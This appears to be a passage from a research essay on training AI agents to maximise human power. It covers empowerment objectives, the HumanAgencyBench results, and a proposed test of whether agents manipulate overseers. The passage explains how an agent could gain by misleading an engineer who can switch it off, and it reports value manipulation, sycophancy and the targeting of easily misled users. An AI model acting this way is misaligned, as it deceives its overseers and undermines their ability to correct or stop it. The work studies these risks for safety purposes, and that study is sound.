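An assistant that maximizes the simple sum of people's power can still sacrifice one person's power to increase another's. For example, it would cut a bystander's power from 2 bits to 0 if that raised the user's from 2 bits to 5, because the sum would rise from 4 to 5. Heitzig and Potham's objective would rule this out because it protects a person's last choice. Their gridworld contained only one person, so it didn't test this protection.

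An overseer may be a bystander. Suppose an agent serves a customer, and an engineer at the company that runs it can switch it off. If only the customer's power counts, and he has 3 bits with the agent's help and 1 bit without it, the agent loses 2 bits whenever the engineer switches it off and gains nothing from her being able to. If the agent can't freeze her but can write to her, it has a reason to mislead her. The argument that lying lowers the agent's score doesn't apply to her, because it depends on the agent counting the power of the person it lies to. Yang and colleagues couldn't have observed such deception, because their simulated people follow planned routes and have no beliefs to distort.

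### How ordinary assistants respond to unusual values

One experiment does measure a form of manipulation, but in ordinary assistants. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models with 3,000 messages from simulated users. They scored six behaviours that they consider supportive of human agency: asking clarifying questions, avoiding value manipulation, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and maintaining social boundaries. Language models wrote the messages and scored the replies, starting from 10 points and deducting some for each fault. The researchers also had 468 people score a subset of the replies.

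In the test of value manipulation, a user states a very unusual value, such as a liking for palindromes, and describes a decision in which that value conflicts with an ordinary benefit such as money. A model does well if it accepts the value and acts on it, and badly if it steers the user towards the ordinary benefit. The researchers chose harmless values because models in early trials had refused to answer messages that seemed harmful, which would have made the results harder to interpret.

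The assistants' support for human agency was low to moderate overall and varied a lot between developers. Anthropic's models scored highest overall across the six behaviours but lowest on avoiding value manipulation, so an assistant with a good overall score may still manipulate people's values. Greater capability and more training to follow instructions didn't consistently improve the scores.

But this test may measure deference as much as manipulation. Suppose a user wants to turn down a salary of £52,000 for one of £25,052 because 25,052 is a palindrome. A good adviser might mention that she would lose £26,948 a year, then help her accept the lower-paid job. An assistant that agrees with everything might score at least as well, although sycophancy can be manipulative. The test of correcting misinformation partly makes up for this by rewarding assistants that contradict mistaken users.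 Both tests score the reply to a single message, so they can't detect the gradual build-up of reliance that Oberman describes.

The test of encouraging learning is relevant to whether people become dependent on an assistant. In one example, a student asks for help with a statistics problem but doesn't want the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked guiding questions and suggested an experiment, and scored 10. Claude 3 Haiku explained the answer directly and scored 0. Both models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current assistants. Sturgeon and colleagues also discourage treating the benchmark as a leaderboard or an objective measure of agency. It would be more useful for comparing a model's scores before and after training it to empower people.

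### The gap between the objective and the trained system

None of the trained human-empowering systems fully maximises human power. Ellis and colleagues used predictable text as a stand-in for low empowerment. Yang and colleagues' program estimates a person's empowerment by trying each of her possible first moves, letting everyone move at random afterwards, and calculating how well her first move predicts where she ends up. But their simulated user plans a route, so the assistant was maximising the power of someone who behaves quite differently from that user. Heitzig and Potham came closest to their own objective, but they stored a separate value for each situation in a table, which is possible only in a very small world.

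Such shortcuts can change what an agent has reason to do. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes an example from Reddy, Levine and Dragan, who studied interfaces that learn to interpret a user's commands. Randomly reassigning the keys doesn't change how much information each command carries, just as swapping the labels on two buttons doesn't change a person's channel capacity. To address this, Reddy and colleagues added a second term to the objective that relies on an assumption about how users adapt to the interface.

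Heitzig and Potham are also unsure whether training will work in larger worlds. The agent first learns how people would act for each goal they might have, which the researchers expect to be reliable. It then has to learn people's power and its own behaviour together. Each depends on the other, because what a person can achieve depends on what the agent will do, so the training may never converge. If situations can recur, the equations may also have more than one solution. Heitzig and Potham hope that an agent that doesn't always take the best action will limit how far errors in one estimate spread to the other.

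Their 2026 paper also describes a problem with predictions that affect what they predict. For example, an agent might predict that a student will fail a course and therefore not offer her a place. She then never learns the subject, and the agent's low estimate of her ability seems correct. An agent could reduce people's options this way without any incentive to deceive them.

The experiments show that training an agent on a measure of someone's power can produce useful help without anyone specifying that person's goal. They also show that such an agent may neglect or harm whatever its score leaves out. This is some evidence against relying on the agent to behave well towards people in general, and it makes the choice of whose power to count as important as the choice of measure. So far, the only evidence that a trained agent would refrain from manipulating the people whose power it counts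 is the argument from its objective.

### What a test of overseer manipulation would need

To test this, researchers would have to let the agent influence an overseer's beliefs, and let her correct or stop the agent based on those beliefs. The agent would also need honest options that sometimes work. They could then train it twice, once free to send any message and once limited to messages they had classed as honest. If both versions had learned to play as well as possible, the difference between their scores would be the strength of the incentive to manipulate. How often the unrestricted agent manipulated her would be a separate result, since a trained agent may miss a lie that would raise its score or tell one that wouldn't.

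The test would also need rival agents in the same world, such as one rewarded when people get what they want. Two earlier examples give predictions that could prove wrong. The table shows how much each agent would gain per person from manipulation.

| Situation | Agent that satisfies preferences | Human-empowering agent |
|---|---|---|
| It can talk a person into the easiest of her four possible goals and leave her other chances unchanged | 0.4 points | 0 bits |
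| It can lie to the two farmers, and an honest agreement works slightly less well | 0.1 points | 0.39 bits |
| It can lie to the two farmers, and an honest agreement works equally well | 0 points | 0 bits |

If the two agents talked people into the easy goal equally often, training would not have preserved the difference between their objectives. If the human-empowering agent lied to the farmers mainly when the honest agreement was worse, its behavior would fit its objective. If it lied just as often when the honest agreement worked equally well, that would suggest it had learned something else or was choosing randomly between equally good options.

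Simulated overseers would make some of this easier to measure. Researchers could record an overseer's beliefs and goals before and after each conversation, and repeat the conversation with different starting goals. If the overseer made the same decision regardless of its starting goal, the agent might have steered it, though good advice can sometimes have the same effect. Researchers would then need to test real people, because a trick that works on a language model may not work on a person, or vice versa.

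Such a test would need many more than five runs. If an agent manipulated its overseer in 1 per cent of conversations, researchers would have only about a 5 per cent chance of seeing it in five conversations, and would need about 300 for a 95 per cent chance. Even 300 might not be enough if the agent manipulated only certain people, as the model trained by Williams and colleagues did when only 2 per cent of users were gameable. A random sample of 300 overseers would include only about six such people, so researchers would have to test easily misled overseers separately. They should also include an overseer whose power the agent doesn't count, because she would be in the same position as Yang and colleagues' bystander.
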